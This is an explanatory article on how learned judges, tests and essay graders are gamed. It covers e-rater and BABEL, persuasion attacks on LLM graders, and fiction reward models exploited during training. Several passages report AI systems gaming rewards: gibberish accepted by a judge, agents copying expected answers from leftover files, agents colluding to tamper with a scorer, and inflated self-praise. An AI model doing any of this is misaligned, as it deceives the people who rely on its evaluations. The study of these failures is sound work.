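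When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned that second judge to recognise correct answers better, it became more accurate on a fixed set of replies but worse as a source of reward. After about 450 rounds of training, the model had learned to submit a single symbol or gibberish, which the judge accepted. Another learned judge, which gave a verdict without writing out any reasoning, showed no such problem. The rules' errors were safer mainly because they were rejections of correct answers, which give a model no reward to exploit. When a judge wrongly accepts an answer, the model is rewarded each time it repeats the trick.

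### Tests have loopholes too

Agents that can use a computer may look for the answers instead of working them out. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, agents reviewing contracts found old result files in their workspace and copied the expected answers from them. They scored 100% on 47 cases, while the same system scored 68.1% in a clean workspace. One case mistakenly required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a fatal violation. No honest reviewer would do that, so the perfect score revealed the cheating. A model graded these answers, but a strict test would have been just as easy to fool if the agents could read the same files.

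Some agents try to manipulate the scoring itself. About 1,200 OpenAI agents helped one another cheat on a hacking test in July 2026, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Their most common reason was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it.

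A test may also be wrong. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) reports an audit of 2,265 tasks. In 1,091 of them, the tests rejected a reasonable alternative solution written by an AI agent. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes a clean-up of a well-known coding benchmark that repaired or removed 480 of its 731 tasks. In one task, agents followed the instructions and reported the name "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample".

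Other tests accept submissions they should reject. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), one project strengthened the tests of a similar benchmark and rejected 2,184 of 11,041 submissions that had passed the original tests. The project's developers first had to correct new tests in 53 of the 500 tasks, because those tests required incidental details of the official solution.

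Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) pointed out in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that wrong programs that pass the tests limit how much repeated attempts can help. Suppose 10% of a model's attempts at a problem are right, 5% are wrong but pass, and the rest fail. The first attempt to pass is right two times out of three, even if the model is allowed a million attempts. The extra attempts don't lower that accuracy because a pass-or-fail test gives no reason to keep searching after the first pass, whereas a judge's score always rewards searching further.

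A test's errors are also as systematic as any judge's, since the same wrong program passes the same weak tests every time. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured how much this matters by training some copies of a small model on 250 Python tasks with about three tests each, and other copies on the same tasks with about a hundred different tests each. The weak tests gave many undeserved rewards, about half of them to programs with real bugs. But the two groups scored only 0.2 percentage points apart on new problems, and undeserved rewards did not become more common over 400 training steps.

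A likely reason is that a wrong program that passes the tests for one problem is useless for the next, whereas an empty phrase that fools a judge may work on thousands of questions. Zhang's models were small and trained briefly, so larger models might learn a more general trick, such as tampering with the tests.

A judge can also catch some cheating that a test misses. A program that just stores the expected outputs will pass the test, but almost anyone who reads it will see that it is a cheat. Zhang cites a 2025 benchmark, EvilGenie, in which language models were good at spotting blatant cases of this. It makes sense to use a test and a judge together because they tend to miss different things.

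### Differences of kind and of degree

A correct program must pass a correct test. If it fails, there is a mistake in the program or the test, and anyone can run it again to find out which. A sound proof checker gives a stronger guarantee, because any proof it accepts is valid. In both cases the connection between verdict and quality is logical, and searching through more candidates doesn't weaken it. A judge's mark has only a statistical connection with quality, and selecting for high marks can break it.

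Tests are also harder to game because a program's comments, its layout and its author's confidence don't affect the result of running it. Nobody can raise a test result by improving these, though doing so might sway a judge.

However, passing an ordinary test is only evidence that a program is correct, and an optimiser selects for passes even when the program is wrong. Tests and judges can both be gamed, and they differ only in how easily. That difference depends on how much of the program's behaviour the test covers, how widely a single trick works and how soon someone discovers it. An expert reading the code may well be harder to fool than three hastily written tests.

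### How soon and how cheaply an error shows

People often call a task hard to verify when they mean that it is messy. *“Messy” tasks vs. hard-to-verify tasks*, a short online post, separates the two using the example of feedback on writing. Whether a writer will find a suggestion helpful is messy, since no simple rule captures it, but it is easy to check by asking the writer. Whether the suggestion helps readers understand the subject is much harder to check. A model can therefore become very good at pleasing writers without helping their readers as much.

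Forecasting shows the reverse. Predicting an election takes messy judgement about polls, candidates and turnout, but on election night anyone can see who won.

*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) places unit tests between proof checkers and the checks available for unstructured writing. A longer scale, running roughly from the easiest work to verify to the hardest, might look like this:

| Work | What would expose an error | How soon | Cost |
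|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A proof checker | Seconds to hours | Very little |
| Code | Tests, and later use | Minutes for many faults, months for some | Computing time, or a failure in service |
| Forecast | The event | On a known date | Very little |
| Legal memo | Looking up the citations; a court ruling | Hours for citations; years or never for the conclusion | A lawyer's time, or a lawsuit |
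| Essay | Checking the facts; a close reading by an expert | Days, if anyone does it | An expert's time |
| Five-year strategy | Results, compared with those of another plan | Five years for the results; never for the comparison | Much of the organisation's budget |

The speed and cost of checking don't always go together. A forecast for 2031 costs almost nothing to check, but nobody can check it before 2031. Even then, a single forecast of 70% is hard to fault whatever happens, so it takes many to show whether the forecaster is any good. An expert could find most of the factual errors in an essay in an afternoon, so a school or a developer can get better marking by paying for more of the expert's time. Paying more does much less to improve the judging of a strategy, because nobody can rerun the same five years with a different plan.

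Parts of a single piece of work can also fall at different places on the scale. An invented citation in a legal memo is nearly as easy to expose as a crash in a program, but a bad prediction of how a court will rule may never be exposed if the parties settle. If a developer checks the citations automatically and leaves the rest to a trained judge model, further training should make the citations reliable, and the remaining errors will tend to be in the legal reasoning.

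## Exam essays graded by machine

Ellis Page, an American educational psychologist, developed the first essay-grading program in the 1960s. He distinguished between a *trin*, an intrinsic quality that a teacher wants to judge, and a *prox*, something a computer can measure that approximates it. Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, quotes Page's 1966 example of diction. No computer of the time could assess whether a word was apt, but it could calculate what share of an essay's words were missing from a list of common ones. That share was a prox for diction because students with better diction probably use less common words.

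The target is an essay's trins, or intrinsic qualities, and the proxy is a mark calculated from its proxes, the measurable features that correlate with them. Page knew the difference but trusted the correlation, because his program's marks matched those of human readers. "The proxes do a good job," he told Education Week (1995) after his software had learned to grade essays from an exam for American teachers. According to the same article, human raters tend to give longer essays higher marks, which makes length a useful prox.

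### A formula fitted to human marks

The best-known successor to Page's program is e-rater, which has graded essays since 1999 for the Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American organisation that runs the Graduate Record Examination (GRE) for postgraduate applicants. *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006) describes the second version. It measured ten features of an essay, none of which depended on whether the essay's statements were true or its conclusions followed. Four were rates of error or poor style, two measured how rare and how long the words were, and two compared the essay's vocabulary with that of earlier essays on the same question. The remaining two, organisation and development, generally carried the most weight. Organisation measured how close the essay came to a five-paragraph plan with an introduction, three supported points and a conclusion,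 and development was the average length of those parts.

By 2016 there were twelve features, and e-rater combined them in a linear formula:

score = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₁₂x₁₂

Each x is the essay's value on one feature. Linear regression fits the weights b so that the formula's scores are as close as possible to the marks human readers gave a sample of essays. E-rater is therefore a learned judge, though a far simpler one than a reward model.

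E-rater did well on ordinary essays. Attali and Burstein compared its marks with those of human readers on more than 25,000 essays from ten groups of candidates. In nine of the groups, e-rater agreed with a human reader at least as well as a second human reader did. Its marks were also consistent across two essays by the same pupil, with a correlation of 0.59, about the same as for the average mark of two human readers (0.58).

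Attali and Burstein warned against judging a grader by its agreement with human readers. A program that only counted words would agree with readers almost as well as they agree with one another, but "clearly, such a system is not valid". In essays written in good faith, length, tidy paragraphs and a wide vocabulary tend to accompany sound reasoning, so a program that measures only those features will rank the essays much as a careful reader would. Essays with sound reasoning but without those features, or the reverse, would reveal the difference between the program and the reader, but a random sample contains few of them. Lincoln's Gettysburg Address, which is 271 words long, is an example. Perelman reports that Mark Shermis, an advocate of machine grading, ran it through several early programs, which gave it only 2s and 3s.

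### Repetition, nonsense and a detector

For ETS's own study, *Stumping E-Rater* (2001), Powers, Burstein and colleagues asked experts in writing, linguistics, testing and software to write essays that e-rater would mark higher or lower than they deserved. Human readers marked the same essays and agreed with one another to within a point 92% of the time, according to a booklet on machine scoring from NCTE, the American association of English teachers. The experts found it easier to get marks that were too high than marks that were too low. Repeating the same paragraphs inflated marks, as did varied sentences, linking phrases and sophisticated vocabulary.

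The asymmetry makes sense given how the formula works. A writer can get too high a mark just by adding things the formula counts, but getting too low a mark requires writing a good essay without those things, and good essays usually contain them.

The 2001 report warned that e-rater might be inaccurate if it were the only grader in an important exam. ETS later added flags for repetition. In their summary of the research, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2014) say that flagged essays go to human readers without a machine score.

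In 2014 Les Perelman, a former director of writing programmes at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a long-standing opponent of machine grading, built the BABEL generator with three undergraduates over four weekly meetings. The program turns one to three keywords into an essay of grammatical nonsense. One of its essays contains the sentence "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration." Perelman paid to submit 38 BABEL essays to the practice website for the GRE, where e-rater was the only grader. Sixteen received the top mark of 6, and the weakest pair got 4 each. Fourteen of the sixteen were between 950 and 999 words long, because Perelman had shuffled together the paragraphs of two shorter essays.

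This shows that e-rater could not recognise nonsense, but a BABEL essay probably would not have succeeded in the exam itself, because a human reader also marked every GRE essay. If the two marks differed too much, a second human reader marked the essay and ETS discarded the machine's score.

ETS replied with a much larger test. For *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (2018), Cahill, Chodorow and Flor generated more than 106,000 BABEL essays on 100 exam questions. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them 4 or 5 out of 6, and its existing flags caught none of them. The 2016 version, which had new measures of coherence and grammar, gave somewhat lower marks on most tasks. The marks did not change on one task, which asks candidates to compare two sources.

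Cahill and colleagues' explanation amounts to an extremal Goodhart effect. The formula uses the value of each feature without checking whether any honest essay has such a value. The BABEL essays' vocabulary values did not overlap at all with those of the students' essays. A human reader would find such a vocabulary suspicious, but the formula added marks for it.

The same peculiarity made the essays easy to detect. Cahill and colleagues trained a classifier, a set of decision trees that vote, on e-rater's own features. It correctly classified all of the 21,851 BABEL essays and 19,409 student essays in a test set that were not in its training data. Of 434,656 other essays from real exams, it flagged fewer than 100. Human readers had given all but one of the flagged essays the lowest mark or declared them unscorable. A false alarm would do little harm, because it would only send the essay to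 another human reader.

Cahill and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect result against one generator doesn't show that the detector would catch other kinds of nonsense, and suggest that an essay with a few nonsensical passages among sensible ones would be harder to catch. They therefore also tried a more general measure, the average similarity in meaning between all pairs of content words in an essay. On an opinion task for learners of English, it separated BABEL essays from student essays almost completely, with averages of 0.093 for BABEL and 0.132 for students. On the task with two sources, the averages were 0.093 and 0.103, and many student essays scored no higher than the nonsense.

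### What a candidate can learn

Perelman replied that ETS had solved a problem that did not exist, because no candidate can run BABEL in an exam hall. He had written it only to show what e-rater did not measure. He argued that the practical danger is that students can learn to do some of what BABEL does themselves, by padding paragraphs and memorising long, rare words. A detector trained on BABEL's output would probably miss such an essay because most of it would make sense.

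His best evidence for coaching comes from ETS's own researchers. Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali found in 2012 that e-rater marked the GRE essays of candidates from mainland China more than half a point higher, on average, than human readers did. They suggested coaching schools might be one reason, because many had students memorise long passages to reproduce in the exam. A human reader who recognised such a passage as slightly off topic might mark it down, but e-rater would reward its good grammar and structure.

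This explanation is possible but has not been demonstrated. Perelman mentions another. E-rater missed about half of all errors with "a" and "the", and he thinks it overlooked these mistakes in the essays of Mandarin speakers. It was much better at spotting non-standard verb forms, and it gave African American candidates lower marks than human readers did. Even when nobody is gaming the test, candidates can gain or lose marks because a proxy fits one group's English better than another's.

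Coaching is also older than machine grading. Perelman cites a 1983 report on placement essays at Brooklyn College, where a whole batch of students used "however", "accordingly" and "therefore" in the same order, paragraph after paragraph. The human readers noticed the pattern, but a program that counted linking words would have given the students credit for it.

A 2014 study by Bejar and colleagues at ETS suggests the opposite. According to a summary by Cahill and colleagues, the researchers replaced up to 5% of the words in real GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms, as a candidate might with a memorised list. Between 80% and 90% of the essays kept the same mark. Perelman objects that 5% is only ten words in a 200-word essay.

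The formula may explain how both results can be true. Suppose that each of ten features adds 0.15 of a mark for every standard deviation above the average. A candidate who raises only vocabulary by one standard deviation gains 0.15, which changes the mark, after rounding to a whole number, for roughly one essay in seven. Raising all ten features by the same amount adds 1.5 marks. These weights are invented, but in the 2006 version of e-rater, word rarity and word length each carried less than a tenth of the total weight on average. Memorising a short list of impressive words therefore helps a candidate little, while memorising a long, correct and well-organised essay could help much more.

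How well such tricks work also depends on the program. Cahill and colleagues describe another 2014 study, in which Higgins and Heilman tested three programs for grading short answers, using longer answers, words copied from the question and general academic vocabulary. Some of these simple tricks had a large effect, but the size of the effect varied greatly between programs, and nobody could have predicted it from the design alone.

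### Graders that respond to meaning

The next generation of graders learned directly from the text of marked essays, without a fixed list of features, but this didn't immediately solve the problem. *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat!* (2020) reports that two such programs gave a nonsense essay from BABEL respectable marks of 22 and 18 out of 30. One of them did so even though it penalised rare words such as "legerdemain" and rewarded common ones such as "celebration", the opposite of the preference BABEL was built to exploit.

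A quarter of a century after ETS's experts fooled e-rater with repeated paragraphs, repetition also worked on a much more sophisticated grader. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM-based AES*, Ravindran and Choi (2025) tested a grader they had built by training DeBERTa, a fairly small language model, on essay marks. Duplicating an essay's text raised its mark by an average of 0.93 on a six-point scale.

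Larger language models that follow instructions do much better. *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (Walsh and Ivan, 2026) tested a grader that used models from OpenAI's GPT-5 family. Students read or watched a scene, such as two friends quarrelling over a group project, and wrote a few sentences about what the people in it should do. The language models checked each answer for signs of particular skills, and a regression formula turned the results into a mark. The basic design resembles e-rater's, but the features depend on the answer's meaning.

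Walsh and Ivan altered 545 of these answers in various ways and graded them again:

| Change to the answer | Average length (words) | Average mark (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 3.11 |
| The whole answer repeated | 107 | 2.82 |
| A sentence naming the skill being tested | 62 | 3.09 |
| A restatement of the scene | 96 | 3.12 |
| A stock sentence promising a respectful approach | 66 | 3.28 |
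| Longer words and more complex sentences | 49 | 3.22 |
| Swapped with an answer about the same skill | 54 | 2.38 |
| Swapped with an answer about another skill | 54 | 1.69 |

Repetition now lowers the mark, empty padding makes no difference, and ornate wording still helps slightly. The average mark fell by only 0.13 when the researchers replaced, deleted or inserted letters at a rate of 30%, which makes a sentence barely legible. They did not try BABEL essays. The nearest equivalent was text with an error rate of 50%, which was close to random letters and received an average mark of 1.70.

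Two weaknesses remain. The stock sentence, which a student could memorise and attach to almost any answer, added 0.17 of a mark. An answer to a different question about the same skill kept about two-thirds of the marks above the minimum (1.38 out of 2.11). Walsh and Ivan call the penalty for off-topic answers heavy, which is fair for an average answer, but a student with nothing to say about the question would still score higher by reproducing a general passage about collaboration than by leaving the page blank. Memorised text was also the most plausible way to fool e-rater.

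Both researchers work for the company that runs this test, and the answers are much shorter than exam essays. The problem is also easier than in a writing exam, because the test measures personal skills and its designers could make the grader ignore spelling and style. An examiner of English has to give marks for good vocabulary, so they need a grader that can detect whether a rare word fits.

Essay length shows how hard it is to decide what a grader should ignore. In one collection of essays discussed in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026), human marks correlated with length at 0.71, and a language model's marks depended on length less. In another collection, the model's marks depended on length more, with a correlation of 0.33 compared with 0.18 for the human markers. *How Far Can Sub-3B Open Language Models Go in Zero-Shot Essay Scoring* (2026) tested models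 small enough to run on a home computer. Most of them gave long essays lower marks than human markers did, and a formula that used only length agreed with those markers better than any of the models did.

The small models failed by the usual measure, which is agreement with human markers. But if human markers give too much credit for length, a grader that matched them less closely might judge writing better.

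### A national exam in Estonia

The fullest trial of language models on a school-leaving exam comes from Estonia, which plans to move its national exams onto computers from 2027. Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, used 1,545 essays from trial exams held in spring 2024, about half by year 9 pupils and half by year 12 pupils. Two human assessors had marked each essay against an official rubric with nine criteria, from the use of sources to punctuation, each worth up to three points. The researchers had several models from OpenAI and Google grade the essays on one criterion at a time, without giving them examples of marked essays. Grading all the year 9 essays with GPT-4.1 cost about $20.

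For year 9, the best model's total differed from the average of the two assessors' marks by 2.7 points out of 27. The worst model's total differed by 4.2 points, mostly because it marked too strictly. Depending on the model, 46% to 68% of the totals fell within the range of the human marks.

GPT-4.1 did worse on the Year 12 essays. It gave them 4.7 points more on average than the assessors, whose average was 13.9, and only 36% of its totals fell within the human range. Telling it to be less lenient reduced the excess to 4.3 points. An exam board could correct a uniform excess by subtracting it, but that wouldn't work if the excess were larger for certain kinds of essay.

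Karjus and colleagues conclude that the models are comparable in accuracy to human raters. The year 9 results support this better than the year 12 results do. On several criteria, such as punctuation, simple statistical models trained on error counts did better than the language models, so Page's proxes are still useful for some criteria.

Human marking is also a less reliable standard than it may appear. In the real year 12 exam of 2024, the two assessors disagreed so much on 8.5% of essays that a third assessor had to mark them. Ninety-six candidates appealed, and 60% of the appeals raised the mark. Other studies are more cautious about machine grading. *Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that current models cannot yet grade that exam on their own. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a review of research on short answers, finds that automatic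 scoring has not improved as dramatically as language models have on other tasks.

Karjus and colleagues then gave GPT-4.1 the year 12 task, two source texts and a version of the rubric rewritten as advice, and had it write 20 essays. The same model graded them under the stricter instructions and gave 19 the full 27 points and the other one 26. It had given the pupils' essays an average of 18.2. Of the 764 essays by pupils, one human assessor had awarded full marks to seven and the other to two, and no essay received full marks from both.

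No human marked the 20 essays, so their quality is unknown. The model may favour its own writing, but it also had the rubric and wrote to satisfy each criterion. Karjus and colleagues point out that students could in principle do the same, and they take the result as a sign that current rubrics describe properties a language model can reliably produce. Students can also put instructions to the grader in their essays. Such instructions raised marks in the Estonian trial, but the grader in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) rejected more than 90% of answers containing them or similar tricks.

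ETS found a similar problem with e-rater. According to Hao (2026), in *AI-assisted Writing*, a post for ETS, e-rater gave essays written by language models higher marks than human raters did. *AI-generated Essays* (2024) reports that trained GRE raters gave essays by various language models average marks between 4 and 5 out of 6, without knowing that a machine had written any of them.

Hao attributes the problem to a change in the essays e-rater scores, not to a flaw in e-rater. It was trained on essays by people, in which correct grammar and clear organisation usually went with good reasoning, but they don't necessarily do so in a language model's essays. This is a causal Goodhart effect, and it can raise a student's mark even if the student only wanted help with grammar. Hao recommends giving more weight to evidence and reasoning, and detecting machine-written essays where the rules forbid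 them. The problem mainly concerns essays written at home, since students can be prevented from using such tools in an exam hall.

### Persuasive wording

Unlike e-rater, a grader that responds to meaning can also respond to persuasion. Hwang, Lee and colleagues tested this in *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025), using solutions to mathematics problems, where persuasion should make no difference. They collected several hundred solutions with deliberate mistakes and added seven kinds of persuasive sentence, such as flattery, claims that an expert had approved the answer, and pleas for sympathy. Fourteen language models then marked each solution from 0 to 5, with and without the extra sentences.

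All fourteen models gave some wrong solutions higher marks when persuasive wording was added. The most effective technique was to suggest that the grader had approved similar reasoning before. Among the four models reported in detail, this had the largest effect on GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose average mark for one set of problems rose by 8%, from 3.88 to 4.19. Larger models were not reliably more resistant. In another model, combining two techniques raised the average by as much as 10.6%. Telling that model to ignore persuasion helped against some techniques but not others, and asking it to explain its reasoning before giving a mark tended to make the problem worse.

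The effects were modest and did not always favour the student. GPT-4o, the most resistant of the graders, gave lower marks on all six sets of problems when the solution included a claim that most people agreed with it. Pleas for sympathy also lowered marks more often than they raised them. All these models are old by late 2026 standards, and the size of the effect on current ones may be quite different.

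The experiment doesn't transfer directly to essays. In mathematics, a grader can ignore anything that isn't part of the solution. An argumentative essay is supposed to persuade, and an appeal to an expert may be good use of evidence or may add nothing to the argument. The designer can't tell the grader to ignore persuasion without excluding part of what the exam tests.

Testing a fixed list of tricks is also a poor guide to what a search would find. *Review Arcade* (2026) describes such a search, in which language models repeatedly made superficial edits to research papers to raise the scores that model reviewers gave them. The overall score rose for 36% of the papers. The study doesn't establish whether human reviewers would also have preferred the edited versions, but it suggests that a grader can resist padding and repetition and still reward changes that add nothing of substance.

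Christodoulou and Wheadon are more optimistic in *The black box of AI assessment*. They work for No More Marking, a company that sells machine grading to schools. Its judges choose the better of two pieces of writing. The company's AI judges agree with human judges 82–83% of the time, while two humans agree about 85% of the time. Christodoulou reviews the largest disagreements after each assessment. She finds that many occur because a human pressed the wrong button or was misled by bad handwriting, and says she cannot see any systematic way to game the AI. She had looked for one mainly by reasoning, and the company was still planning more formal attacks.

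As a safeguard, human judges make 10% of the company's comparisons, which is enough for people to see every piece of writing twice. This should reveal an essay that only a machine would like. Christodoulou and Wheadon also worry that teaching will change, and the safeguard offers less protection against that. If teachers learn that a certain structure or stock phrase wins marks, and human judges like it too, the two kinds of judge will keep agreeing while pupils' essays become more alike.

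## Fiction written for a model's taste

A teacher marking an essay can look up its dates and check whether its argument is coherent. A short story has far less to check, so its mark depends mostly on the judge's impression of the prose. Developers now use language models to judge fiction, and some train other models to write what those judges prefer.

### High marks for nonsense

Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, started with three plain sentences about a man walking down a street in the rain and seeing a surveillance camera. He produced increasingly far-fetched versions by adding words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon. The most extreme versions were almost pure nonsense, and one contains the phrase "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum". He then asked OpenAI's GPT models to rate the literary quality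 of each version out of ten, and repeated the tests many times.

Heilig published a first experiment of this kind in August 2025, the month OpenAI released GPT-5, and a second in March 2026, which covered models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The models consistently rated the nonsense higher, even with their reasoning features switched on, according to *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, an AFP report in The Star. The report gives no average scores, so the size of the preference is unclear.

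Someone judging literary quality could reasonably prefer almost any attempt at style to three flat sentences. The model's mistake is to keep giving high ratings once the words stop making sense together. E-rater also rewarded nonsense, but it measured only surface features of a text, whereas a GPT model can usually explain what a sentence means.

After the first experiment, Heilig noticed GPT describing some of his test phrases as a "literary experiment". He took this to mean that someone at OpenAI had seen his work and taught the model to recognise them. If so, that training did not remove the underlying taste, since later models still preferred nonsense. Heilig also found that adding nonsense to an argument could push the model's evaluation of it in either direction.

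In another experiment, the judge seems to have better taste. Moëll (2026), in *What is Good?*, took five passages by well-known authors, damaged them in various ways and had the model DeepSeek R1 score each version out of ten. Simplifying the structure lowered a passage's score by 2.8 points on average, and replacing the author's voice with a generic one lowered it by 2.3. All the changes together lowered it by 5.6. Simplifying the vocabulary reduced the score by only 0.4, although the model's written reasoning contained praise for the authors' choice of words.

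The model was clearly responding to more than rare words. But Moëll's changes all made the prose plainer, so a judge that rewarded elaborate writing regardless of quality would also have lowered its scores. Testing whether a judge rewards quality or just ornament requires prose that is elaborate and bad, which Heilig supplied. DeepSeek R1 may also have been rewarding fame. In a related test, it named the author or the book in its reasoning for four of five literary extracts, and gave the lowest score to the one it failed to name.

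### From a judge's taste to a writer's style

Heilig's experiments show what GPT models favour as judges, but not why GPT-5 writes as it does. Some readers complained that its literary prose was nonsense. One explanation was that OpenAI had trained it to please other language models instead of people, but this is an inference. A model may also write and judge with the same taste because it learned both from the same texts, or because human raters rewarded ornate prose.

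Training a model against a learned judge can make its prose overwrought. In *POLARIS*, Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write long stories, using Google's Gemini 3 Flash to score each story on qualities such as character depth and distinctive voice. While developing the method, they found that models trained towards the desirable qualities wrote "systematically purple prose", so they added a penalty for overwrought language.

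With that and other penalties in place, the training worked. In a blinded comparison, human readers clearly preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's. They had little preference between its stories and those of a model three times its size. Gemini 3 Flash, the judge that had supplied the rewards, rated the improvement as larger than people did. It placed the trained model 134 Elo points above the larger one, a lead that normally means winning about two comparisons in three. It also ranked stories by GPT-5.4 above the published human stories in the test.

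### Human juries

Henry Shevlin, a philosopher of AI at the University of Cambridge, agreed that the nonsense could "short circuit" a model's judgement, but he doubted that people are very different. A dispute over a literary prize gives his doubt some support.

In May 2026 "The Serpent in the Grove", by the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir, won the Caribbean round of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. The judges praised its "lyrical precision" (Global Voices, *The serpent in the code*, 2026) and called its language "precise yet richly evocative" (The Week, *AI row casts a shadow over literary prize*). Many readers online thought the prose so mannered that a machine must have written it. The foundation behind the prize examined the regional winners' drafts, notes and timestamped documents and concluded that none of the winners had used AI. The story then won the overall prize, from 7,806 entries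 (Repeating Islands, *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review*, 2026).

*LLMs Are Revealing How Low the Bar Is*, a critic's essay, points out that people also write "nonsense prose full of incoherent metaphors". The critic thought the story was badly written and was mainly puzzled by how it had won an award for precision. If the critic is right, a human jury had the same weakness as Heilig's models.

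But the critics may have been the ones who misjudged the story. Many of them already suspected that a machine had written it when they read it, and *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) cites experiments in which people found identical metaphors more meaningful when they believed a famous poet, rather than a computer program, had written them. Prejudice may also have played a part. NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026) reports similar accusations at several prizes that year, all against non-white authors. One of them, the Caine Prize winner Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza, was also cleared.

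The dispute therefore shows that careful readers can disagree completely about rich, metaphorical prose, but not that a jury would give a prize to a passage about eschatons and fluorescent hum, since nobody has offered such a passage a prize. Even if people and models were equally easy to impress, a jury reads each entry a few times at most, while a trained judge model can score hundreds of thousands of stories during a training run. Shevlin thought the weakness was easiest to exploit where people rarely check the results, as when academic journals use language models to review submissions.

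### The better judge trained the worse writer

*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared two learned judges by training the same language model against each. The researchers, who work for Alibaba, mainly used writing tasks in Chinese, from literary pieces to text messages. One judge was an ordinary reward model, which scored each piece on its own. The other read two pieces together, wrote out principles suited to the task, criticised both pieces and then scored them. With this pairwise judge, the writing model received a reward of 1 when a piece beat another of its own attempts, chosen at random, and −1 when it didn't.

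| | Trained against the reward model | Trained against the pairwise judge |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length of a response | 1,872 | 1,292 |
| Mean length of self-explanation | 417 | 58 |
| Score on WritingBench, a public benchmark | 8.87 | 8.29 |
| Score on the company's own test | 2.83 | 3.84 |

Self-explanation is text that a model adds to a piece to justify or praise it. Models trained in this way often write at length about how perfectly they have met the request, even when they haven't. The model trained against the reward model wrote about seven times as much self-explanation.

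Early in training, that model's responses had also turned into largely unreadable gibberish. WritingBench, which uses a language model to score responses, still gave it the highest score in the comparison, above DeepSeek R1 (8.55). The company's own test, which used a different learned judge, ranked it well below DeepSeek R1. The researchers knew which ranking to believe because they had read the output.

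Before training, the reward model had looked like the better judge. It matched people's preferences on 64.7% of pairs of creative and cultural writing, compared with 57.5% for the pairwise judge.

Jia and colleagues changed the training algorithm along with the judge, so the experiment doesn't prove that pairwise judging caused the improvement. The two methods' results also differed less when training started from a model that had already learned to write from examples. In 166 comparisons of the two resulting models, people preferred the one trained with the pairwise judge 28 times, preferred the other 18 times and called 120 a tie, so the difference could easily be chance.

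### What an agreement figure leaves out

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) provides the most systematic measurements of agreement between models and readers of fiction. It uses stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post short stories in response to a prompt and readers vote for the ones they like. Each test item is a pair of stories written for the same prompt, one of which received clearly more votes despite being posted later. The longer story won in about 65% of the original pairs, so the researchers removed pairs until length no longer predicted the winner.

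The best general-purpose judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, picked the winner in 73% of the 2,480 test pairs. Reward models trained on 43,827 similar pairs reached 78%. Asking one kind of trained judge to reason before choosing reduced its accuracy to 72%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

An agreement rate such as 73% is an average over ordinary stories, and it doesn't limit the damage optimisation can do. Suppose one story in a thousand has a quirk that the judge always ranks first and readers always dislike. The quirk will appear in about five of the 2,480 test pairs, so it can lower the judge's agreement with readers by only about 0.2 percentage points. But anyone who takes the judge's favourite from a thousand stories has a 63% chance of getting one with the quirk.

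Fein and colleagues' test with new stories shows that a judge can be much less useful away from its test set. They had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and their best reward model picked the best and worst of each set. People then chose between the two. They preferred the story the model had rated best 56.4% of the time, which is better than chance but far below the model's 78% accuracy on the test set, even though the best and worst of 64 stories should be easier to tell apart than two arbitrary ones. Part of the drop may not reflect a flaw in the judge. Stories by one model for one prompt can be very similar, and when readers disagree with one another, even a perfect judge can't match them all.

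The researchers also tried this reward model on five collections of writing from another group, mostly edited drafts by language models. Its accuracy on four of them was between 47% and 54%, about the same as chance.

### Galactic stories

Another group, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), then trained a writing model against the LitBench judge in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. The judge's score rose throughout the training, but the stories' quality on a separate benchmark, EQ-Bench Creative Writing, peaked at 58.9 out of 100 and fell to 54.8 by the end. By then, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. In its private reasoning before each story, which the judge never saw, the model named the Reddit forum in 1% of cases at the start and 59% at the end.

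Baldo and colleagues' remedy is to look for such habits while training is still going on. Every five steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 recent stories, each labelled as scoring above or below the average for its prompt. It looks for flaws that the high-scoring stories share and describes the clearest one as a penalty. The penalty counts only if the flaw appears in stories for at least two different prompts and no existing penalty covers it. A smaller model then checks every new story against the current list, and the reward becomes:

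reward = judge's score − 0.5 × number of penalties that apply

A penalty leaves the list once none of the checked stories triggers it. Over 200 steps the method produced 15 penalties for fiction, including these:

| Step | Habit |
|---|---|
| 10 | Dialogue that contradicts itself in order to sound profound |
| 25 | Extra scenes and epilogues that take a story well past 2,000 words |
| 40 | Cosmic stakes, such as a sheep whose existence stops a continent from being destroyed |
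| 50 | Paragraphs of sentimental summary after the story has ended |
| 85 | A whole society invented as a transparent metaphor for one emotional lesson |
| 95 | A villain who gives in after one short speech |
| 135 | A twist in which the hero's guilty act turns out to have saved many lives |

Padding was hard to eliminate. The method penalised it at step 25, in a slightly different form at step 30, and again at step 45.

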